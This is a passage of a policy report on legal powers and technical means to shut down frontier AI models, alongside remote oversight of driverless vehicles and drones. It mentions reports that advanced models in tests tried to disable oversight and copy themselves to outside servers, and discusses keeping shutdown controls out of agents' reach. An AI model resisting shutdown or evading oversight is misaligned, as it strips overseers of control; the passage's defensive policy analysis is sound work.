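In the United Kingdom, members of both houses of Parliament have tried to add shutdown powers to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first version in the Commons as new clause 12. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The Commons debated it with many other amendments on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments put to a vote, and new clause 12 was not among them.

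Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, then proposed a revised clause in the Lords. Its text appears in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments up to 21 August. The clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system available to a substantial number of people in the country or to providers of essential services.

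The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. This is a stricter test than the American one. The Secretary of State could act before a catastrophe occurred, because a reasonable likelihood of one would be enough.

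Sobel's clause placed the preparatory duties on data centre operators alone, while the Lords version extends them to AI providers. Both groups would have to install the equipment needed to comply, give the government a secure communication channel and hold regular exercises. They could resume operations after reporting on the incident and taking measures to prevent a recurrence, whereas the American draft gives companies no way to resume. Failing to meet the duties would be a criminal offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

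The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). The government's opposition makes the clause unlikely to become law. A major vote on the whole bill was due on 24 November (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

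The government has instead introduced an amendment, on 19 October, that would help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticised the clause for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. A power to inspect does not give the government a way to stop a future incident.

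### Existing law in the European Union and Montana

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. This duty did not yet apply in December 2026. It also works at a different level from the American bill, because when an employer stops a recruitment tool, the frontier model underneath keeps running for its other users.

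Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. Because the article covers only the EU market, a provider could comply by closing its service to EU customers while still running the model outside the EU. The article also does not require providers to build and maintain a shutdown mechanism in advance.

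As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law is weaker and requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. A good policy would probably include a way to switch the AI off, but the law does not expressly require one.

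### Whether release depends on the ability to shut down

The Kill Switch Act would create an ongoing duty backed by fines. A covered company could release a model without applying for a permit or first showing the Department of Homeland Security that the shutdown function works, so the government might learn of a defect only when it needs the function. In California, by contrast, a manufacturer cannot put a driverless taxi on the road until the state has accepted its application, though some of the required evidence may be weak.

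Under Baroness Kidron's "red lines" amendment to the British bill, certain AI products would need approval from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, before anyone could make them available in the UK. The provider would have to show that the product cannot cross any of several red lines, the first of which includes evading human oversight or shutdown.

This condition concerns the model's abilities, whereas the Kill Switch Act concerns the company's. It would be very hard to satisfy, because tests can show that a model resisted shutdown in a particular situation but can't prove that it is incapable of resisting in any situation. The amendment's scope is also uncertain. It covers only "relevant digital services", and Kidron introduced another amendment to find out whether that term includes chatbots.

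In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate. It would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, but it would not require them to demonstrate a shutdown. A separate bill from Sobel goes further and would ban the development of superintelligent AI, but the UK government declined to support it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

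| Measure | What it would stop or control | Is release conditional? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Training, and all copies the developer controls | In part: no permit, but shutdown ability required before training | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Inference, user access, selected accounts, the system | No | In a House committee |
| "Last-resort" clause (UK) | Data centres and widely deployed AI systems | No | Proposed amendment; government opposed |
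| "Red lines" clause (UK) | Release of models able to resist shutdown | Yes, on approval by the AI Security Institute | Proposed amendment |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A single high-risk system | Yes, on a conformity assessment, which many providers carry out themselves | Enacted; not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A model's availability on the EU market | No | Enforceable since August 2026 |
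| Montana Right to Compute Act | Nothing expressly; requires a risk policy | No | In force |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Deployment by developers outside the testing programme | Yes, on taking part in federal testing | Senate bill introduced in 2025 |

### How a shutdown would proceed

Suppose a developer learns that agents running on its newest model are breaking into other companies' networks, and decides to stop the model everywhere. Suppose also that the model runs on 1,000 servers. The developer operates 700, two cloud partners operate 250, and the other 50 are inside the private networks of customers with strict security requirements.

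The developer first has to identify what it needs to stop. Customers may know the model by several names, and the developer may have adapted versions for law firms or programmers. An order that names only the main version would leave the adapted ones running, even though they may have the same fault. To prepare for an emergency, the developer needs to keep an up-to-date inventory of which weights are running where.

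Stopping inference on the developer's own 700 servers is the simplest step. Staff block new requests, end those in progress and unload the weights from the processors. They also have to change the software that manages the servers, because it commonly restarts any program that stops unexpectedly and may have the model running again within a minute.

Terminating user access is a separate operation, in which staff cancel every customer's login and access key. Outsiders can then no longer reach the model, but the developer's own employees and automated systems may still be using it. This would be enough if a customer caused the problem, but it would not stop an agent working inside the company, which is closer to what happened in the OpenAI case.

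Suspending selected accounts causes less disruption than shutting down the whole model, but it requires better information. The company has to connect the harmful activity to an account, and an attacker with stolen credentials may be using dozens. Blocking a pattern of use, such as requests to scan networks for weaknesses, also catches new accounts, but it will stop security staff who make the same requests legitimately.

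The remaining 300 servers in the example belong to other organisations. A cloud partner might give the developer direct control over its copies of the model. Otherwise, the developer has to ask the partner to stop them, and depends on the contract and on someone at the partner answering. Copies on customers' private networks are harder still to stop, because some of these networks have no outside connection and a remote command can't reach them. If the developer stops only its own 700 servers, it removes 70% of the capacity, but this achieves very little if the harmful agents were running on the other 30%.

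Even a complete stop does not undo what the agents have already done. An agent is usually an ordinary program that sends a request to the model, carries out the reply and repeats. Once the model stops responding, the agent gets no new instructions. But a script it has already copied to another machine keeps running, and an agent designed to use several models may switch to a competitor's model. The company therefore needs to find and stop the other programs the agents started, often on computers it doesn't own.

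Dependent services should start moving to a backup before the shutdown if there is time. For example, an electricity company might use the model to sort reports of fallen power lines. If the model is shut down without warning, those reports could pile up unread. An earlier version could take over if it is ready to run, has enough servers and does not have the same defect. If it does have the defect, the company needs people who still know how to sort the reports by hand.

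There is decent evidence that developers can carry out the simpler part of this process. Anthropic's models went offline after the Commerce Department's June directive, and Roll Call (2026) describes the block as temporary, so access later returned. In that case the company cooperated and the models did nothing to prevent the shutdown. The Kill Switch Act includes its first and third kinds of covered incident because this may not always be true. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, notes in the sponsors' press release that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If agents built on a model also maintain the company's servers, the company should keep the shutdown controls where those agents cannot change them.

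### Why nobody can recall released weights

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and downloads in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. The recipient can then run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop it by cutting off access.

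A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can remove them from its website and withdraw the licence. This prevents some new downloads and may persuade large companies to stop using the model, but it does not delete existing copies. No one can count those copies, because people pass them to one another, and a search for identical files would miss any that users have compressed or trained further. Stolen weights present the same problems, and the thief has no incentive to obey a shutdown order.

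SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting the full shutdown to copies under the developer's control, which matched what a developer can do. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider how developers make their weights available when updating its definitions, but it creates no way to recall weights once they are released. In an interview reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu's case for the bill concentrates on "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer keeps.

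The British clause has an advantage for open models because an order to a data centre stops whatever is running there, whoever developed it. The largest open models need several powerful processors to run at a useful speed, and many of those processors are in commercial data centres. Such orders would therefore reach much of the large-scale use inside the country, though not a server in an office basement or a data centre abroad. Developers lose full control of a model once they publish its weights, so a shutdown duty that begins after release comes too late.

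### Objections to a government shutdown power

Critics of the American bill worry about political misuse. According to the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026), the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". For example, an administration might describe a chatbot's unwelcome answers about an election as an unintended goal and order the developer to restrict the chatbot.

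The draft contains some protection against this. The Secretary must find that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, act proportionately and report to Congress, and the company can go to court. But these safeguards are limited. The officials consulted don't have to agree, the report to Congress has no deadline, and the official who issued the order also decides any request to reconsider it. The main weakness is that the draft defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that the required finding is easy to make.

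Lieu replies that the government already shuts down models and does so badly. Lieu argues that officials in the June case "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a global shutdown. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah described the same decision in the Commons as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). If both accounts are right, an order aimed at foreign nationals cut off access for every user.

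This argument is persuasive for having a procedure, but less persuasive for the one in the bill. The bill would leave the export controls unchanged, so an administration that found the new process inconvenient could still use them instead. A better version would specify which power the government must use in an AI emergency and narrow the definition of loss of control to conduct that causes or threatens serious harm.

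A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the model. Under the draft, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident. A Secretary could therefore issue an order proportionate to a break-in at one company without considering the hospitals that would lose a service. The duty to notify users helps them only if the notice arrives before the model is shut down.

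The British power to close a data centre carries a larger risk of disrupting unrelated services. Sobel told the Commons that almost all digital activity relies on data centres. A building that hosts a dangerous AI system may also host a bank's payment records and a council's emergency telephone system, and cutting off its electricity would stop them all. The clause requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament within seven days, but does not expressly require them to try a narrower measure first.

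The Lords text also contains an easily corrected drafting error that weakens its protection for companies. The Commons version guaranteed written notice and access to the High Court when officials used their enforcement powers, such as closing premises. The peers inserted a new subsection without updating the references, so the guarantee now refers to the subsection on prison terms and fines. Even in the Commons version, the guarantee covered enforcement against suspected offences and did not expressly extend to the original shutdown direction.

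Officials could also shut down the wrong model. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible. An official who wanted to order a shutdown on the second day might have known that an AI agent was involved but not whose it was. Shutting down every leading model as a precaution would have done great damage, including to defenders using AI to investigate the breach. The incident reports that the bill requires would help officials identify the right model only if they came quickly, and companies would have 15 days to submit them.

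The UK government objects that a national shutdown power would achieve little because the same models would remain available abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point to the BBC about superintelligent systems developed in the United States. Both are right that Britain could not stop an American developer's training run by closing a British data centre. But their argument is weaker in the emergency the clause describes, in which an AI system is damaging British networks and some of the machines involved may be in Britain. Lord Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for that situation, as quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, which also argues for relying less on foreign technology.

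American supporters of the Kill Switch Act also argue that a reliable shutdown would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says in the sponsors' press release that customers will trust developers who can stop their agents. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is strong support for requiring companies to maintain a switch, but it does not settle who should be allowed to order its use. Congress could pass that requirement without creating a power to order shutdowns, and the case for the requirement is considerably stronger.

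## The communication link and what happens when it fails

Remote intervention depends on a chain of equipment. A camera on the vehicle films the scene, a computer compresses the video, and a modem sends it over a mobile network to a control room, where another computer decodes and displays it. The remote person's command then travels back to the vehicle, where it goes to the steering and brakes in remote driving, or to the driving software in remote assistance. Every step adds delay, and the radio connection can lose data in either direction.

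### Where delay and loss arise

The network may cause only a small part of the video delay. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in Modena, Italy, in which a moving car sent video over 5G and over a short-range radio system with roadside receivers. Transmission typically took 18 to 20 milliseconds (ms) over 5G and 2 to 3 ms over the roadside system. In a separate laboratory test, most images took 150 to 160 ms to get from the camera to the screen. A faster mobile network could therefore remove only about a tenth of the total. The researchers consider the total acceptable for remote driving, although it exceeds the 100 to 150 ms they give as the usual target.

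*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a real car on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. Video took 202 ms on average to reach the screen, and sometimes more than 300 ms, though the measurements were accurate only to about 50 ms. A command and the car's reply took 47 ms in total. The car's steering added further delay, so carrying out a steering command could take up to 750 ms, including the network delay. The researchers judged their system safe only below 20 km/h.

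Data loss varies from street to street. In Modena, 5G delivered nearly all the data on most of the route but only about 90% at some complex junctions and between tall buildings. The losses at complex junctions matter for remote assistance because vehicles are also likely to need help there. The roadside system worked very well within range of its receivers and failed abruptly outside it.

An average latency does not show these variations. Earlier research that Cauchi and colleagues cite suggests that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing. A regulator therefore needs to know the worst delays and where they occur, as well as the average.

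### The latencies companies report

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies about the latency between their vehicles and their remote staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives their answers. The table below lists them with the distance a car travels at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) during each delay.

| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
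| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 1.3–1.9 m; worst case 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional, vehicle to staff | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, staff to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given | – |

These figures are for one-way latency, but an intervention requires transmission in both directions. If Waymo's overseas latency is the same each way, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres during the two transmissions, not counting the time the remote person takes to think. The equivalent distance for Motional is 5.1 metres.

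The figures may not be comparable, because the senator's report does not say whether they include the delay from the camera, video compression and screen, which accounted for most of the total in Modena. A company that measured only network delay could report 20 ms for a system that another company would report as 170 ms. Tesla's missing figure is a particular concern because the company told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

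Waymo argued that physical distance matters less than network infrastructure, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replied that the company's own figures undermine this. Both are partly right. Waymo's overseas staff are in the Philippines, roughly 11,000 km from California, a distance that light in an optical fibre covers in about 55 ms. Distance therefore explains at least half of the 100 ms gap between Waymo's two latency figures. Better routing and equipment might reduce the rest.

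### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

A remote driver steers by making constant small corrections. When the video is delayed, the driver sees where the car was several metres earlier, and each correction also reaches the car late. The driver may keep turning after the car has straightened, and then have to correct in the other direction. The usual remedy is to slow down.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 10 people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while their commands were delayed by between 0 and 500 ms. As the delay grew, participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. The first significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests that participants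 were already working harder to compensate.

The researchers suggest a maximum delay of 400 ms because their measurements changed little beyond that point. This limit seems too generous. Performance had already deteriorated by 300 ms, and the measurements may have levelled off only because participants could not compensate any further. The experiment was also small and used a simulated robot, so its thresholds are at best a rough guide for a car in traffic.

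Real networks can easily exceed these delays. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports delays over 4G of about 100 ms from the operator to a test vehicle and 300 ms in the other direction, with no artificial delay added. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a study on public roads in Las Vegas, found that latency and limited physical feedback from the vehicle both affected drivers' perception and control.

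Delay usually matters less for advice because the vehicle continues to drive itself. If a remote assistant confirms that a lorry is parked and the taxi may pass it, the lorry will almost certainly still be parked half a second later. Zoox told Markey that its vehicles, like Waymo's, can reject guidance that no longer fits the scene, but such checks can fail. A federal investigation found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

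Some of a remote assistant's commands are urgent, though. An order to stop is much less useful if it arrives half a second late, and "go now" may be dangerous if a gap in traffic has closed. According to the senator's report, no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. One limit for all commands would probably be too strict for route advice or too loose for stop orders. A regulator could set a limit for stop orders alone, measured from the moment the camera records a hazard and not counting the assistant's response time.

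### What the rules require of a vehicle's link

California sets no maximum latency, but applicants must disclose average and maximum latency in their safety case. The state relies on continuous monitoring, a redundant network and the manufacturer's description of what protects the vehicle if the link degrades or fails. For testing without a driver on board, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires the manufacturer to describe what data it monitors and what it will do once a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, including who is responsible for each task.

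Read literally, the redundancy requirement covers only the network used for monitoring. A manufacturer might therefore comply with a backup that reports a vehicle's position and status but is too slow to carry video. If the main link failed, remote staff would know that the vehicle had stopped but could not see why.

The rule also sets no standard for how independent the two networks must be. Two mobile networks may share a mast, a cable or an electricity supply, so one power cut could disable both. Combining technologies can help, as in Modena, where 5G continued to carry video when the car left the range of the roadside receivers. Even so, a regulator should ask what the two networks have in common, and whether the operator has ever tested the backup by switching off the main one.

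California asks the manufacturer to describe how the vehicle responds to a lost link, whereas Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio connection to its Technical Supervisor breaks. Several American companies told Markey that their vehicles often do the same, typically by pulling over, when they cannot reach remote staff in time.

The hard part is deciding how long a vehicle should keep driving without a link before it stops. A taxi travelling at 50 km/h takes 36 seconds to drive through a 500-metre tunnel with no mobile signal. If its software begins an immediate stop after 10 seconds without a link, the taxi will halt about 140 metres inside, where remote staff cannot reach it. A longer limit would get it through the tunnel but would also let a taxi with a broken modem drive unsupervised for longer elsewhere. A better design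 would use a map of known gaps in coverage and let the vehicle finish crossing them before it looks for a place to stop.

### How a drone responds to a lost link

A drone's software detects a lost link when it receives no valid message for a set time. It then follows a programmed procedure, commonly with four stages, though not every drone can perform all of them.

1. **Hold.** The drone hovers or circles, because many interruptions are short. In January 2023, a faulty satellite antenna cut the link to a drone over the English Channel for several minutes. It entered a holding pattern until the link returned, according to a report from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2023).

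2. **Return.** If the link stays down, the drone flies back to its base on a programmed route. It needs a working navigation system, a height that clears obstacles, and enough power. A drone that is 10 km from base and flies at 20 metres per second needs a little over 8 minutes to return. If its battery will last 12 minutes, it can hold for less than 4 minutes, and for less still if it is to keep a reserve.

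3. **Land.** If the drone cannot reach its base, it lands somewhere else, preferably at a site the operator chose before take-off.

4. **End the flight.** If the drone cannot land under control, or is about to leave its permitted area, the operator or an automatic system forces it down. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* (2026) describes a test flight over Salisbury Plain in December 2025 in which a navigation fault took the drone outside its programmed boundary. The team lost control of it and ended the flight after confirming that it was over a safe area.

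The first step, recognising that the link has failed, can also go wrong. AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution MK 2.3, G-TEKG* (2025) describes a flight from Lydd Airport in February 2025 during which the control station lost power, probably because someone had unplugged a laptop and tripped a circuit breaker. Poorly labelled cables slowed the repair, and staff needed 18 minutes to restore limited control. The drone could fly home automatically after losing its link, but it was still receiving a "heartbeat", a regular signal that indicates the link is working. It therefore kept circling and would have continued until the heartbeat stopped or staff regained control.

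A heartbeat should depend on the control system as well as the radio. If it comes from a transmitter that works independently of the pilot's controls, it shows only that the transmitter has power.

In the European Union, drones in the class required for the standard BVLOS scenario need a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to others. The remote pilot must also receive one alert when the link is degrading and another when it fails. The first alert may give the pilot time to turn back before losing control.

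US rules for small drones under Part 107 are less specific. The pilot must check before take-off that the control links work, and an operator seeking a waiver for BVLOS flights can propose its own lost-link procedure. Under the proposed Part 108, operators would have to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for handling a lost link, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. They would also need FAA approval for the areas where they fly, which would let the agency examine coverage before flights begin.

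### When the emergency switch fails as well

A crash at Goodwood Aerodrome in England on 4 July 2019 shows what can happen without an adequate fallback. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) reports that the pilot of a 95 kg drone lost control about a minute after take-off, during a demonstration for about 200 guests. A colleague tried to operate the "kill switch", which should have stopped the motors, but it had no effect.

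The drone had no satellite navigation and could not return home. Its software responded to the lost link as programmed, by levelling the aircraft and keeping the motors at their last setting, which in this case made it climb. It reached about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, before its battery ran down. It fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

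The drone's emergency kill switch used a different radio frequency from the flight controls and had its own battery. But its radio link worked in one direction only, so the team could not tell whether it was still connected. They had tested the switch on the ground before take-off, but had checked radio reception around the flying area only for the flight controls. The operator's safety case also said that every spotter would carry a kill switch, but there was only one switch.

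The kill switch and flight controls also shared a relay that supplied power to the flight controller. The designers had wired it to leave the power on if the kill switch failed. This was defensible, since a fault in the switch would otherwise have brought the drone down, but it also meant that a failed switch looked the same as a working one until somebody needed it.

Investigators could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder. The operator blamed a frequency conflict, probably the result of incorrect radio settings. Whatever the cause, the failure of the switch shows regulators why an emergency channel should report its own status continuously and why the operator should test it at the greatest distance at which it might be needed. The AAIB also found that the Civil Aviation Authority had approved the flights without inspecting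 the aircraft, and recommended that it examine such onboard safety systems in detail.

### Accepting periods without human control

No radio link works all the time, so a regulator that permits driverless vehicles or drone flights beyond visual line of sight has to accept some periods when nobody can intervene. If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 operates for 16 hours a day and has a working link 99.5% of the time, it is out of contact for about 5 minutes a day. Across the fleet, that adds up to 80 hours of operation a day.

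Losing the link may be acceptable if a vehicle can drive safely and find a good place to stop without it. Such a vehicle needs remote staff less than one that depends on them to avoid a collision. A remotely driven car is at the other extreme, because it loses its driver when the link fails. A better automatic fallback therefore weakens the safety case for requiring constant human control.

However, the San Francisco blackout showed that many stopped vehicles can obstruct a city even if none of them crashes. If they stopped because the mobile network failed, the fallback has created a need for remote intervention, but remote staff cannot move any of the vehicles until the network recovers.

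A rule that relies on automatic fallback should specify how long a machine may operate out of contact, where it may go, and who can move it if the link does not return. A driverless taxi, for example, might need a control that firefighters can use at the roadside or a recovery crew nearby. Without these requirements, the rule would give up human control in the conditions most likely to cause trouble.

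### Keeping an AI model out of its own stop command

For frontier AI, the main concern is whether the stop command has to pass through the model itself. If staff send the model a written instruction to stop, the model processes it like any other input. It may end its task, but it may also misinterpret the instruction or continue regardless. The command then relies on the cooperation of a system that staff are trying to stop because it is behaving badly. A reliable stop command acts on the systems around the model, such as the program that runs it or the servers' power supply, and does not depend on how the model responds.

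The relay in the Goodwood drone suggests that a developer also needs to trace the whole path of the shutdown command and remove any parts it shares with the model's agents. For example, a separate shutdown program might rely on the same login system as the agents, and a fault in that system could then disable the shutdown program along with everything else.

Developers could also make stopping the default, with each server running the model only while it kept receiving fresh authorisations from a separate control system. This is easier to justify for a server than for a drone, which falls if its power is cut, though a false alarm could still interrupt a hospital's service. Staff would have to be able to operate the control system that sends the authorisations. Otherwise the authorisations could continue after staff had lost control, as the heartbeat did at Lydd, and keep the model running.

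## How many remote staff are needed and who they are

A stopped vehicle with a perfect connection still has to wait if every remote assistant is busy. Some regulators therefore limit how many machines one person may look after, while others let the operator decide how many people it needs. The number of machines one person can handle depends heavily on the job. Someone who has to watch every machine continuously can look after only a few, but someone who answers occasional requests can serve dozens.

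### Limits on machines per person

China's 2023 national guidelines require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. A fleet of 3,000 taxis would need 1,000 officers on duty at once. To cover every hour of the week with officers who each work 40 hours, the operator would need to employ about 4,200.

Drone rules usually allow each pilot one drone by default. Under Part 107, a US remote pilot may fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA waives the limit. Light show operators use these waivers to let one person fly hundreds of drones in a programmed pattern over a closed area. Each waiver covers a particular kind of operation, so a number acceptable for a light show may not be acceptable for deliveries over houses. The EU's standard scenarios also limit each remote pilot to one drone. An operator that wants more must apply for an authorisation and justify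 the number in its risk assessment.

The proposed Part 108 would limit an operator with a permit to 100 active drones for package delivery, or 25 for work such as aerial surveying. These limits restrict how many aircraft can need help at once. However, the proposal sets no fixed number of drones per flight coordinator, so an operator could still assign too many to one person.

California sets no ratio of remote staff to driverless vehicles, but asks the manufacturer to describe how it determines the number of remote staff available. In a 2024 draft of the rules, the state asked manufacturers to assess the maximum number of vehicles for their remote staff, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. That maximum would have given inspectors a figure to compare with actual staffing, whereas a description of the manufacturer's method may not include one.

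The California DMV proposed that manufacturers report the size, location and response time of the crews that collect stranded vehicles. It dropped the idea, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), because companies objected that these details change with operational needs. The same reasoning probably applies to remote staff. It is a good reason not to fix a number in a permit, but a weaker reason not to ask for one, because the manufacturer could report a minimum or a formula tied to the size of its fleet.

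| Regime | Limit on machines per person | Who decides the number |
|---|---|---|
| China, driverless taxis | Three | National guidelines |
| California, driverless vehicles | None | The manufacturer, which describes its method to the DMV |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | None | The vehicle's keeper, who must ensure that someone carries out the Technical Supervisor's duties |
| US drones, Part 107 | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | The FAA, case by case |
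| US drones, proposed Part 108 | None fixed, though permits limit the fleet | Mainly the operator |
| EU drones, specific category | One in the standard scenarios | The aviation authority, for other flights |

### California's attempt to set a ratio

In 2026, California's legislature considered SB 1246, a bill from State Senator Dave Cortese that originally required one remote assistant or remote driver for every three vehicles. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, listed this ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates" in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. By May, the ratio had become one to five for passenger services, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026).

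Cortese argued that remote staff were responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time and that firefighters and police officers did not have time to wait for them. Waymo's figures support the first claim. The company has about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of about 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43. A ratio of one to five across the whole fleet would require 600. The comparison is rough, because Waymo has not said how many of the 3,000 are on the road at once and the bill would have covered only those in California.

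The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) recommended removing the ratio, arguing that the vehicles would improve and that a law based on today's models would soon be out of date. It also called a $5,000 penalty for missing the ratio too heavy for a new industry. It suggested waiting, as the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association had, to see how companies coped with the state's new deadline for answering emergency calls.

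The committee also cited research by Bogg and Birrell, which found that people supervising automated vehicles performed best with five and could manage up to nine for short periods before they started to miss things. People with only three tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and take over unnecessarily. If that result holds elsewhere, China's ratio could make supervision slightly worse as well as more expensive.

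However, the researchers studied people who watched vehicles continuously, which Waymo's remote assistants do not do. The study is good evidence about a Chinese safety officer or a drone pilot with several aircraft on a screen, but a legislature can learn little from it about how many assistants a company needs to answer requests. That number depends on how often requests come and how long they take.

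The legislature replaced the ratio with a duty to respond. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires manufacturers to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. Manufacturers must also secure enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions they expect.

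This is better than a ratio in principle, because a company whose vehicles rarely need help can employ fewer people. But it has three weaknesses:

- The law does not define "immediately". A company could argue that a two-minute wait meets the standard on a busy night.
- The manufacturer estimates its own peak in communications demand. If its planners never consider a citywide power cut, they will arrive at a low figure and the company can comply with it.
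- The new civil penalties do not cover the duty to have enough remote staff. They apply to failures to send technicians to the scene and to vehicles that obstruct emergency work for more than 30 minutes.

The staffing duty also has an exception for vehicles whose mobile connection is affected by a wider telecommunications failure outside the manufacturer's control. This is fair to the company, since adding assistants would not help it reach a disconnected taxi. But the duty may then lapse during a disaster, when a city most needs the vehicles moved.

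### How many requests a team can handle

Waymo's 70 assistants serve the whole fleet, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the taxis send requests for help, which no company has disclosed. The request rates in the table below are therefore assumptions, as is the handling time of 30 seconds per request. At that speed, one assistant can handle 120 requests an hour, and 70 can handle 8,400.

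| Assumed requests per taxi per hour | Requests from 3,000 taxis per hour | Assistants fully occupied | Result with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 45 to spare |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 | 20 to spare |
| 3 | 9,000 | 75 | Backlog grows by 600 requests an hour |

In the last row, the team is only five people short, but the wait keeps growing. A taxi that requests help after one hour joins a queue of 600 and waits just over four minutes. After two hours, the wait is more than eight and a half minutes. The queue shrinks only when the taxis make fewer requests or more assistants start work.

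The result is just as sensitive to handling time. If each request takes 45 seconds, two requests per taxi per hour are enough to occupy 75 assistants. Handling times may well rise during an emergency, when scenes are more confusing and other vehicles crowd around a taxi that has waited several minutes.

The 70 include the US-based team that handles crashes, so some of them may also be unavailable for routine requests. If 10 are busy with crashes, the other 60 can handle 7,200 requests an hour.

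The same ratio of assistants to taxis can produce very different waits in small and large fleets. If one assistant serves 43 taxis and is busy 90% of the time, the average wait in a standard queueing model is four and a half minutes, because requests arrive at random and sometimes come together. If 70 assistants share the requests from 3,000 taxis and are also busy 90% of the time, the average wait is just over a second, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. A ratio that gives Waymo more than enough assistants could therefore leave a newcomer with 40 vehicles dangerously understaffed. This is probably the best argument against writing a single ratio into law.

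### Why averages mislead

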